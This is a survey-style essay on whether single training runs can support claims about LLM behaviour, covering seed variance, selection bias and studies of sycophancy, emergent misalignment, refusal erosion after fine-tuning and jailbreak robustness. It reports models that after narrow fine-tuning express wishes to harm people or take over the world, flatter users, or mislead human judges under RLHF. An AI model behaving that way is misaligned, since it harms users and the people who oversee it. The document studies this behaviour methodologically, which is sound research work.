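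Other behavior hardly depended on the seed. All three Qwen runs reasoned in Greek, which the original model had not done on any of 1,000 questions, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos take this as a sign that such behavior is more stable than accuracy. But the standard deviation of length was about 7% of its mean, slightly more than the 6% for accuracy. Length seems to differ from accuracy in the size of the effect instead. Fine-tuning cut the typical length from 1,010 words to about 150, roughly 80 times the run-to-run standard deviation, whereas the largest single-run effect on accuracy was 1.4 times σ.

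### Significant results that point in opposite directions

Some papers attach a significance test to a single-run result, but *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how little such a test can establish about the training method. Mendi and Bent used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide, after some written reasoning, whether to speak or stay silent. To test whether the decision depended on what the reasoning contained, they cut the reasoning off halfway in one condition and replaced it with neutral filler of the same length in another. In the untrained model, the cut changed 27.7% of the decisions and the filler changed 40.3%. The 12.6-point gap measures how much the surviving half of the reasoning contributed.

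They then did three training runs with a reward for correct decisions only, and three with an added bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

All six gaps were statistically significant on their own. For the reward without the bonus, the p-values were 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025, yet one of the three gaps had the opposite sign. Each test compares two conditions on the same examples for one finished model, so the sign can differ between models.

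A team that ran each reward once would have gotten one of nine possible pairs from this table. Six pairs favor the bonus, by as much as 18 points, two favor the plain reward, and one is a tie. Even all six runs together don't settle which reward is better, because the means differ by 5.5 points and the standard error of that difference is about as large. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run is the proper unit of inference. Their experiment varied the reward, but the argument applies directly to retraining experiments that vary the data.

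### Reasoning gains that disappeared on retesting

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested dozens of published models that other groups had trained to reason about math. Supporters of the noise view often cite this work, but its seeds affect only decoding, the sampling of answers from a finished model, so it provides no estimate of σ.

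Decoding noise alone was large enough to undo many claims. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Many of the retested models started from a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its larger R1 model. This 1.5B model averaged 28.7% on the AIME over ten decoding seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The Open-RS developers had trained it further with reinforcement learning and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. On retesting, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the AIME, and none of their gains over the starting model was statistically significant. Hardware also affected scores, with one unchanged model varying by up to 8 points between computing clusters even after averaging over seeds.

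Other gains held up. DeepScaleR, trained from the same 1.5B model, reached 37.0% on the 2024 AIME and 30.3% on the 2025 edition, up from the starting model's 22.3% on the latter. Reinforcement learning also produced clear gains when it started from base models, which had more room to improve. One 7B model went from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 math problems. Supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning of stronger models did well on nearly every test.

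The gains that vanished had no support even before anyone considered training variance. Those that remained are real properties of the released models, but each model came from a single training run, so the same recipe might not produce them again. DeepScaleR's recipe probably would, because its advantage on AIME was 8.3 points, and *Bringing Value Models Back* found a standard deviation of only 1.2 points between training runs on the same AIME.

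### An audit of claims about bad behavior

Retraining experiments are usually about traits such as sycophancy, so claims about those traits test the noise view better than math scores do. According to each of the five claims below, a change in the training data, or in what a model sees during training, changed an unwanted behavior or repaired a fault in the feedback.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, further fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on synthetic examples in which a user's stated opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Wang (2024), in *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures*, applied a similar idea with GPT-4o. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulates users who compare pairs of answers with varying care, then drops the least attentive fifth before DPO.

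In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose training data is public. In part of its preference data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one wrote every rejected answer. They trained one model on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The fifth claim comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), who gave a policy and its reward model full stories instead of shortened ones.

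The run counts in the table follow each paper's description of its main comparison.

| Source | Reported effect | Runs per arm | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Models repeat the user's opinion 4.7 to 10.0 points less often | 1 at each of four model sizes, compared with the starting model | 1,000 questions in each of three opinion sets; 2,500 false sums |
| Wang | Lower sycophancy rate; the abstract gives no figure | 1, compared with the untrained model | 100 true-or-false questions |
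| *Users as Annotators* | Average reward up by over 10%, win rate by about 5% | 1 | Reward scores and win rate against the starting model |
| Blank and colleagues | Sycophancy of 35% with the original labels, 0.6% with reversed ones | 1 | 1,000 exam questions, each with 11 kinds of pushback |
| Chandna and colleagues | Accuracy of 72% with full stories, near chance with shortened ones | Apparently 1 | Questions about stories, with two possible answers |

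Seed noise does not plausibly explain the result of Blank and colleagues. Even with σ at 4.4 points, a 34-point gap would be more than five standard deviations of the difference between two runs. They also trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. Students became more sycophantic as the sycophancy of the teacher behind the preferred answers increased relative to that of the other teacher, and this relation accounted for 76% of the variation between students. Each pair had one run, but random seeds would hardly produce such a trend across 15 runs.

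The effects that Wei and colleagues report are small enough for σ to matter. If σ for their agreement rate were 1 point, a fall of 4.7 points would be clear. If it were 4.4 points, about one run in seven would show such a fall by chance. But agreement fell at all four model sizes, by an average of at least 7 points, and with four runs even a σ of 4.4 gives that average a standard error of 2.2. So the claim that the data reduces agreement with users' opinions looks sound, while the differences between sizes may be noise. The effect did not extend to every test, however, and the smallest model began to agree every time the user endorsed a false sum.

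The other two sycophancy and feedback results are weaker. Wang's experiment tested on 100 questions, which alone can give a score a standard error of up to 5 points, so it could reliably show only a large change even if training were perfectly repeatable. *Users as Annotators* reports a 5% improvement in win rate, which is hard to interpret without repeated runs. Its simulated users add more variation, since another simulation would have produced different labels.

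Five claims are too few to describe a whole literature, but they show that the noise view is much stronger against some published effects than others, even with the same number of runs.

### A false result that more runs would have confirmed

The fifth claim comes from a dispute in which seeds turned out to matter little. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human judges but no better at the task itself. In one of the paper's tasks, the policy reads a story, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice.

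Chandna and colleagues reran the original code for this task with a general-purpose reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then noticed that in several runs the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never saw the story. With a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

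In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team defends the setup as realistic because truncation is common in training software and human judges rarely have time to check a long text. Whether or not the setup is realistic, repeating the original experiment with new seeds would have made its result look more reliable. Retraining experiments can mislead for reasons other than run-to-run noise, and more runs don't protect against a flaw that all of them share. More runs may also be impractical, since each corrected run took eight A100 GPUs about three days and the team doing them could run only one at a time.

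### Why the published average can still be wrong

Defenders of single runs reasonably reply that noise does not bias an estimate. If many teams test the same kind of data change with one run per arm, some will overestimate the effect and others will underestimate it, and the average will be about right. They argue that a hundred small experiments by different groups are therefore worth more than a few heavily repeated ones, especially since the small experiments also cover more models and datasets.

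The reply works only if the results that reach readers are a fair sample of the results that teams obtain. Suppose that 100 teams each test a change whose true effect Δ is 2 points, with σ at 4.4 and one run per arm. The difference each team observes has a standard deviation τ of 6.2 points. If all of them publish, the average will be close to 2, with a standard error of 0.6. Now suppose that a team publishes only when its observed difference exceeds a threshold c of 5 points. For normally distributed differences, the average published effect is

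Δ + τ · φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − Δ) / τ

φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the right of a. About 31 teams publish, and the average effect they report is 9.0 points, more than four times the true effect. If the change has no effect, about 21 teams still publish, and they report an average of 8.5 points. A reader of the published papers could barely tell a modest effect from none, and more papers selected in the same way would make the average look more precise without correcting it.

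This can happen without anyone hiding anything. With their five extra corpora, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had six chances at a good score. If six corpora are equally good and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best of six single runs will beat a single baseline run by 5.6 points on average. A team that stops searching once it finds an improvement has selected its result before it starts writing the paper. Expectations also influence which results get reported. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found several errors in their scoring and test data, and they report that the resulting false findings lasted as long as they did because they matched what the two expected. Researchers often publish a welcome result without the second check they would give a surprising one.

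The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues fit this account. For the 1.5B models, they mostly found scores substantially lower than the published ones, whereas unbiased noise would have produced higher scores about as often as lower ones. Selection could explain the drops, but so could developers tuning their test settings to favor their own models.

Selection does more damage when σ is larger. If σ is 1 point instead of 4.4, a change with no effect passes the 5-point threshold only about once in 5,000 attempts, so single-run results of that size are fairly trustworthy. Many of the accuracy averages in recent reinforcement learning papers vary by about 1 point or less. Researchers have measured σ far less often for sycophancy, needless refusal and similar behaviors, so a reader who sees a 5-point improvement in one of them usually cannot tell whether σ is small enough to trust the result.

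## The view that a few reruns settle large effects

Some researchers argue that many alignment questions concern changes too large for noise or selection to explain, and that three to five runs per arm can establish them. For example, all three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Qwen runs reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did. Harmful behavior can also change a lot. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to prompts outside those domains 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

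With n runs in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If σ is 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiments, the standard error falls from 6.2 points with one run per arm to 3.6 with three and 2.8 with five. With three runs per arm, a true effect of 25 points is seven standard errors, and an effect of 5 points is 1.4.

Reruns also help reduce selection bias. When a team repeats both arms after seeing a striking result, the new scores have not been selected for being striking. Their average is unbiased if the team excludes the first run and reports the reruns regardless of the result.

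A few runs are best suited to showing that an intervention changes a behavior at all. It takes more evidence to show how much the behavior changes, or which of two interventions changes it more.

### Harmless data and harmful requests

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, saving a copy after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share that each one fulfilled, which they called the harmfulness score.

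Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model scored 0.73 and another 0.82. A 9-point range across five runs suggests a σ of about 4 points. Random sampling of the answers would by itself produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so training probably accounts for most of the spread. This was the most extreme case the team found, so σ is probably smaller in the other configurations.

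Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, from 0 to 0.7 had a smaller effect in the same experiment. The fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled slightly more requests on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded that raising the temperature reduced the number of requests fulfilled.

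Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the new content or the fine-tuning process caused the damage. They had Llama answer the questions in both datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, again with five seeds. The resulting models were only slightly more harmful than the starting model, and far less harmful than the models fine-tuned on the original answers. Most of the damage therefore came from the content or format of the original answers.

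The effect did not go in the same direction for every model. GPT-4o-mini became safer on average across five seeds of fine-tuning on Alpaca, possibly because OpenAI builds safety measures into its fine-tuning service. Five runs on one model can establish an effect for that model, but they provide little evidence about others.

### Large compared with σ

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* shows how claims of different sizes can come from one set of runs. The team took survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans, and built training sets with between 0% and 100% Democratic answers, in steps of ten percentage points. It then measured how often each trained model gave the Democratic answer, as a share of the answers that matched either group's.

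The models amplified imbalances in the data. When 60% of the training answers were Democratic, Llama-3.1-8B sided with the Democrats 72% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The team repeated the experiment with three seeds for three base models and five sequences of training methods, and the amplification reappeared. The typical standard deviation across seeds was between 1.2 and 7.6 percentage points, depending on the model and sequence. For all three models, the spread was smaller when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning than with supervised fine-tuning alone.

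A rerun is hardly needed to show that the data shapes the model's opinions, since going from no Democratic answers to only Democratic answers moved Llama's agreement with Democrats from 0% to 99%. Amplification is a smaller effect. The 12-point excess in the example is about three times the σ of 4.2 points for that model and method, so one run is suggestive and three are fairly convincing. With the sequence that amplified least (supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO), even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. One Llama model trained this way on 80% Democratic answers sided with the Democrats only 74% of the time, so it showed no amplification. Since σ for that sequence was 3.6 points, that single run doesn't settle what the average would be.

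An effect can also be small in absolute terms and still clear after five runs. *SD-Search* trains a model to write better search queries using information about which of its earlier attempts succeeded. Across five seeds, it answered an average of 42.8% of questions correctly, against 40.4% for AutoRefine, a baseline that rewards only the final answer. Both had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and *SD-Search* scored higher on every seed. The paper calls five seeds a modest sample and does no formal test, but a standard t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.002.

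The same five seeds do not settle the comparison with a second baseline, Thinker. Thinker averaged 42.9% with a standard deviation of 0.7, so either method could be about a point better. The gain over AutoRefine is also unclear on some individual benchmarks. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the averages were 0.6 points apart and the standard deviations were about 1 point.

### Emergent misalignment in twelve open models

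Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. A version trained on secure code gave no such answers.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the effect again. The insecure-code model did worse than the secure-code model on every test, by as much as 23 points on a test of deception. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure-code model's.

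They then trained 12 open models on each kind of code, with two seeds. Each model completed 240 sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table gives the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive gap means that insecure code made the model less aligned.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Significantly worse on |
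|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | +3.06 | +4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | +1.02 | +1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | +0.99 | +2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | +1.34 | +2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | +0.34 | +1.00 | Second only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | +0.33 | −0.37 | Neither |

The other six models had gaps between −1.46 and +0.35, none of them significant, and one of the six lacked a result for the second seed. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only 2 of the 12 models show the effect consistently.

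Counting significant seeds is a crude way to judge consistency, though. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance on its first seed (p = 0.051), and all three models with one significant result had positive gaps both times. The tests also leave out the variation between training runs. This matters for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose gap was nearly significant in one direction with the first seed (p = 0.057) and significant in the other direction with the second (p = 0.038). Mendi and Bent found similar sign changes.

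Pooling the eleven models with two seeds gives an estimate of the missing variation. If the spread is the same for all of them, a single gap has a standard deviation of about 0.53 points, and the average of two gaps must exceed about 0.8 points to differ clearly from zero. Four models pass this test, the two that Schreiber and Goldstein counted plus Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. But the assumption of equal spread is doubtful, because the same rule would imply that insecure code clearly improved GPT-OSS-20B, whose average gap was −0.97, although neither of its two results was close to significant.

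The number of affected models thus depends on the criterion, but the result for DeepSeek-V3.1 does not, because even its smaller gap is almost six times the pooled standard deviation. The size of the gap is still uncertain, since the second gap was 44% larger than the first.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the effect to training for too long. In five of the seven cases with a significant gap, they found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. The best stopping point also varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. At step 12, the model had learned only 75% of the task. A team that chose its stopping point from a single run could stop too late in the next one.

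### Why the replications disagree

Later work often treats these results as a limit on the original finding. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls the phenomenon far less universal than the first study suggested. It also cites a 2025 study by Dickson, in which fine-tuned open models gave misaligned answers well under 1% of the time, though that was still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

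Much of the disagreement seems to come from the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became significantly misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. Models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, while those trained on incorrect financial advice gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. But insecure code did increase discriminatory answers on a larger test, so the eight questions missed some changes.

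The effect of model size is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, but they warn that one or two of the largest models could account for the correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. The two results are compatible, because Domingues and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion parameters and Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment only above 200 billion.

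Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset, and they note that their error bars leave out seed variation. But six of the eight models became clearly more misaligned on average across the datasets, while training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect. Seed variation alone is very unlikely to produce that pattern. The order of the models in the middle of the ranking is less reliable, because three of them had average shifts of 0.217, 0.220 and 0.236 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result.

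Runs of one model on advice data also seem to agree closely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no meaningful example. The largest such difference in alignment shrank as they added test questions, which suggests that much of it was test-set error.

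### Three runs say little about σ

Critics of small reruns point out that three scores give a very imprecise estimate of σ, the run-to-run standard deviation. If the scores happen to fall close together, an effect can look far more certain than it is.

One reply is that a large effect can be clear without a precise estimate of σ. Suppose a team expects relabeling to reduce sycophancy, and all three relabeled runs score below all three unchanged runs. If the labels made no difference, this would happen by chance in one experiment out of 20. With five runs in each arm, complete separation in the expected direction would happen in one out of 252. The calculation assumes only that the runs are independent and interchangeable, so it works for any σ. Three runs per arm are still modest evidence on this basis alone, and the argument for them also requires the gap to be many times larger than any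 plausible σ.

Another reply is to estimate σ by pooling runs across arms. The value-preference experiment had three seeds at each of 11 mixtures, and its reported spreads pool all 11. If σ is similar at every mixture and the runs are independent, the true σ is probably between 0.8 and 1.4 times the estimate. The real uncertainty is larger, because runs at different mixtures reused the same seeds and often started from the same earlier checkpoint.

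Neither reply helps much with rare failures. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will fail, and a 59% chance that none of five will. A few runs can therefore support the claim that a data change usually reduces a behavior, but not that it does so reliably.

### Flaws that every run shares

The other main objection is that reruns don't remove a flaw that all the runs share, as the dispute over the shortened stories illustrated. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found such a flaw in their own experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage caused misalignment, as in earlier work. In the second, about 40 good examples were enough to remove most of it, and the model then stayed aligned even when trained on the risky advice again.

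This apparently large and lasting repair depended largely on the good answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. New seeds would probably have reproduced the original result, because every run would have used the same long answers.

Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. Their evidence is stronger against the quick repair than against the misalignment itself, which they reproduced. They used one base model and reported no comparison of seeds, so they don't show how much the corrected result varies between runs.

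Format can matter as much as length. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training examples so that the same content appeared either as conversational advice or as code. The change of format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This may help explain why misalignment from insecure code has been harder to replicate than misalignment from bad advice. Comparing a code dataset with an advice dataset therefore can't show whether content or format caused the difference, however many seeds each one gets.

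Test questions can introduce a shared error too. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original team chose its eight main questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behavior. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Retraining the model and reusing the eight questions would have reproduced the higher figure.

Defenders of using only a few reruns can accept all of this, because they claim only that a few runs show whether a difference between two arms is real. Finding the cause takes other arms, such as a placebo arm or an arm trained on good answers of matching length. If the effect is large, each of those arms also needs only a few runs, so a team with ten runs could put three into each arm of the main comparison and the other four into a control arm.

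## The view that reseeding post-training leaves out most of the variance

Those ten runs would normally share the same base model, sample of training examples and hyperparameters. Some researchers object that this makes the runs too alike, so the spread across seeds may understate how much the result would change if another team repeated the experiment from the beginning.

### Why more reruns stop helping

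Bouthillier and colleagues put the objection in mathematical form. Let V be the variance of one run's score when everything varies, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs that share a base model, a data draw and settings. The average of k such runs has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV

As k grows, the first term shrinks toward zero but the second rises toward ρV. Reruns of this kind, however many there are, therefore can't estimate the average better than 1/ρ fully independent runs would. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred reruns do no better than two independent runs.

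The team measured this on five small tasks, including image and text classification. Any number of reruns that changed only the initial weights gave at most about as much information as two independent runs. Reruns that varied everything except the hyperparameter search gave as much information as 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

Part of that gain has little to do with training, because the largest source of variance was the data split, and a new split changes the test examples as well as the training examples. On the classification tasks, the spread from new splits was close to what the size of the test set alone would produce, so a larger test set would have removed much of it. Newer work on language models better separates the variance due to training from the variance due to testing.

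### Refusal across 75 pretraining runs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied how much a model's refusals depend on its pretraining run. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of small language models that covers 25 data recipes. A recipe is a pretraining corpus and how it is filtered and mixed. For each recipe, DataDecide has three 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same safety training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with two post-training seeds each, which produced 150 models.

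They then sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts, which are designed to get a model to fulfill a harmful request. An automatic classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave every model a non-refusal rate on every prompt. For each pair of models, they correlated these rates across prompts. Rates estimated from 20 answers are noisy, so they corrected the correlations for this noise, and two models with identical true rates would score 1.

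| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | If one model answers a prompt at least 90% of the time, chance that the other does too |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run, but not the post-training seed | 0.984 | 75% |
| The pretraining data, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and different pretraining data lowered it by only another 0.032. The same order held in all 25 recipes. The gap between the first two rows also appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters and with different safety data, though the team tested these variations on only one recipe. So a researcher who reseeds post-training and finds that the same prompts fail each time has learned mostly about one base model.

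The result is different for the average refusal rate, where the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the base model for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. This does not contradict the correlations, because if a model answers more often by the same amount on every prompt, its average refusal rate falls but its correlations with other models stay the same.

The standard deviations were 3.5 percentage points for the recipe, 2.7 for the base model and 2.1 for the post-training seed. For models from one recipe, the last two figures imply a ρ of about 0.62, so any number of post-training seeds on one base model gives at most as much information as 1.6 independent models. If a team estimates a recipe's average rate by training one base model with four post-training seeds, the spread across the seeds suggests a standard error of about 1 point, but the true standard error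 is 2.9 points. Two base models with one seed each would reduce it to 2.4 points with half as many post-training runs. Comparisons using one model per recipe ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from the six-model averages 23% of the time.

These figures don't establish that the base model matters more than the post-training seed for average refusal, because the interval for the difference between the two variances includes zero. The shares also depend on the measurement. With a different classifier, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the base model's rose to 49%. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the base model accounted for 72% of the variance, clearly more than the post-training seed.

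Post-training seeds also had a substantial effect on averages. The team trained one fine-tuned model with three DPO seeds, and the refusal rate varied by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the source of the prompts. An exact repeat with the same seed changed it by at most 1.6 points. This also suggests, again from a single repeat, that post-training amplifies tiny disturbances less than training from scratch does.

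Other studies of pretraining seeds give mixed results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was moderate (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers. The models had no post-training, so the study can't compare the effects of pretraining and post-training seeds.

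In existing comparisons, whether the pretraining seed or the fine-tuning seed causes more variation depends on the behavior. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differed more across pretraining seeds than across fine-tuning seeds. Chang and colleagues note that earlier work on BERT found that ordinary task predictions varied more with the fine-tuning seed, although measures of social bias did shift with the pretraining seed.

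### The same seed gives a different base model

A pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. To test whether it also fixes the later pattern of refusals, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed. The initial weights matched the original's exactly. But in short test runs, the weights of runs with the same seed began to differ at the first step, because GPU arithmetic is not deterministic. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's and those of a run with a different seed.

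For this recipe, post-trained models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order did not detectably raise the correlation. The similarity therefore comes mostly from starting post-training with the same weights, which can't be reproduced from the seed alone. The intervals for these comparisons account for variation in prompts but not in base models, and the reruns all repeated one original run.

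The study was limited to models with at most 1 billion parameters and to post-training without reinforcement learning. The post-training seed set only the order of the examples, so the 19% leaves out variance from which examples are drawn and from sampling during reinforcement learning. Post-training that includes those sources could account for a larger share of the variance.

The classifier also overcounted non-refusals, putting them at 53% of answers, while a human audit lowered the estimate to 28%. The pattern still held with human labels on four models, where pairs from the same pretraining run correlated 0.156 higher than pairs from different runs (interval 0.036 to 0.294).

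### Data draws and seeds in a computer-use agent

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, varied the sample of post-training data, which Chang and colleagues did not. They fine-tuned Holo3-35B-A3B, a model that chooses one action at a time from a screenshot, to repair specific failures on copies of commercial websites. In one task the model had to stop once it had placed an order. In another it had to click a form field that it usually skipped, and in the hardest it had to click a search filter that it wrongly treated as already on. The score is the share of held-out screens on which the model takes the right action.

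For each task, Sahu and Pandey collected three independent batches of training data and trained on every batch with the same eight seeds, which makes 24 runs. This is a crossed design, and it allows a variance-components analysis, which splits the spread of scores among its sources. Each score is treated as

overall average + effect of the data draw + effect of the seed + residual

The table gives the estimated standard deviations, except for a component of 0.10 to 0.13 for the choice of test screens. The last column, calculated for this report, combines the seed and residual components.

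| Task | Average score | Data draw | Seed | Residual | Reruns on one data draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after ordering | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Click the form field | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Click the search filter | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Sahu and Pandey conclude that the seed matters little, since it accounts for at most 10% of the variance, and that the data draw dominates on the hardest task, where it accounts for 48%. They advise researchers to control the data draw first and the seed second.

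The small seed component measures only what a given seed does consistently across all three batches. Seed 3 puts the examples in a certain order, but each batch has different examples, so there is little reason to expect seed 3 to be good or bad in every batch. Whatever a seed does in one batch but not in the others goes into the residual, together with the effects of GPU nondeterminism. A researcher who reruns training on one dataset with new seeds will see the seed component and the residual together. On the hardest task, their combined spread is 0.25, almost the same as the 0.26 for the data draw.

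The reruns therefore varied widely. Sahu and Pandey describe the residual as run-to-run variation, and they mention one configuration that scored 0.05 and then 0.86 when retrained. Their results support a weaker version of the objection. On the hardest task, reruns on a single data draw miss about half of the variance, so even an unlimited number of them would give no more precision than about two runs on fresh draws. On the two easier tasks, the limit would be roughly three to five runs on fresh draws.

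Even the 0.26 is uncertain, because it is based on three batches. Assuming normally distributed effects, the interval runs from about 0.12 to beyond the largest value that scores between 0 and 1 could produce.

How a team simulates a fresh draw of data also affects the measured spread. When Sahu and Pandey took subsamples from one batch instead of collecting new batches, the spread on the hardest task fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of 24 runs on subsamples scored below 0.10, compared with 3 of 10 runs on independent draws. Bootstrapping one dataset, as Bouthillier and colleagues do, could hide variation in the same way if the dataset came from a few related sources.

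### Two retractions and some doubtful statistics

Sahu and Pandey report that replication overturned two of their own findings. In a single run at each size, performance had risen from 0.47 to 0.82 as the number of training examples went from 4 to 16. When they repeated the experiment with three data seeds, the averages from the smallest set to the largest were 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40, and the upward trend disappeared. They had also claimed that training could not teach the model to click the search filter, after the model succeeded on none of 14 test screens. Five later runs scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76 on new screens.

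The reported average for those five runs is 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.63. The interval comes from pooling 105 results, 21 screens for each run, and resampling them as if they were independent. But results from the same run are correlated, so for a claim about the training procedure the sample size is 5. The standard deviation across the five runs is 0.39, so the standard error is 0.39/√5, or 0.17. With the t-distribution multiplier for five runs, 2.78, the 95% interval is 0.05 to 1.02.

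The next table repeats the calculation for all four corrections that the pair trained with five seeds. It caps the upper limits at 1, the highest possible score.

| Correction | Average of five runs | Published interval | Interval with the run as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after ordering | 0.97 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Click the form field | 0.71 | 0.58–0.84 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Click the search filter | 0.53 | 0.44–0.63 | 0.05–1.00 |
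| Fill in a text field | 0.14 | 0.08–0.19 | 0.08–0.20 |

The interval for the search filter now extends down to 0.05, which is also the untrained model's rate. Training still had an effect in at least one run, because the untrained model is fixed and has no training variance, and a score of 0.81 on 21 screens can't be a chance departure from 0.05. But the procedure's average success rate is almost unknown. The interval for filling in a text field hardly changes, because those five runs happened to score similarly.

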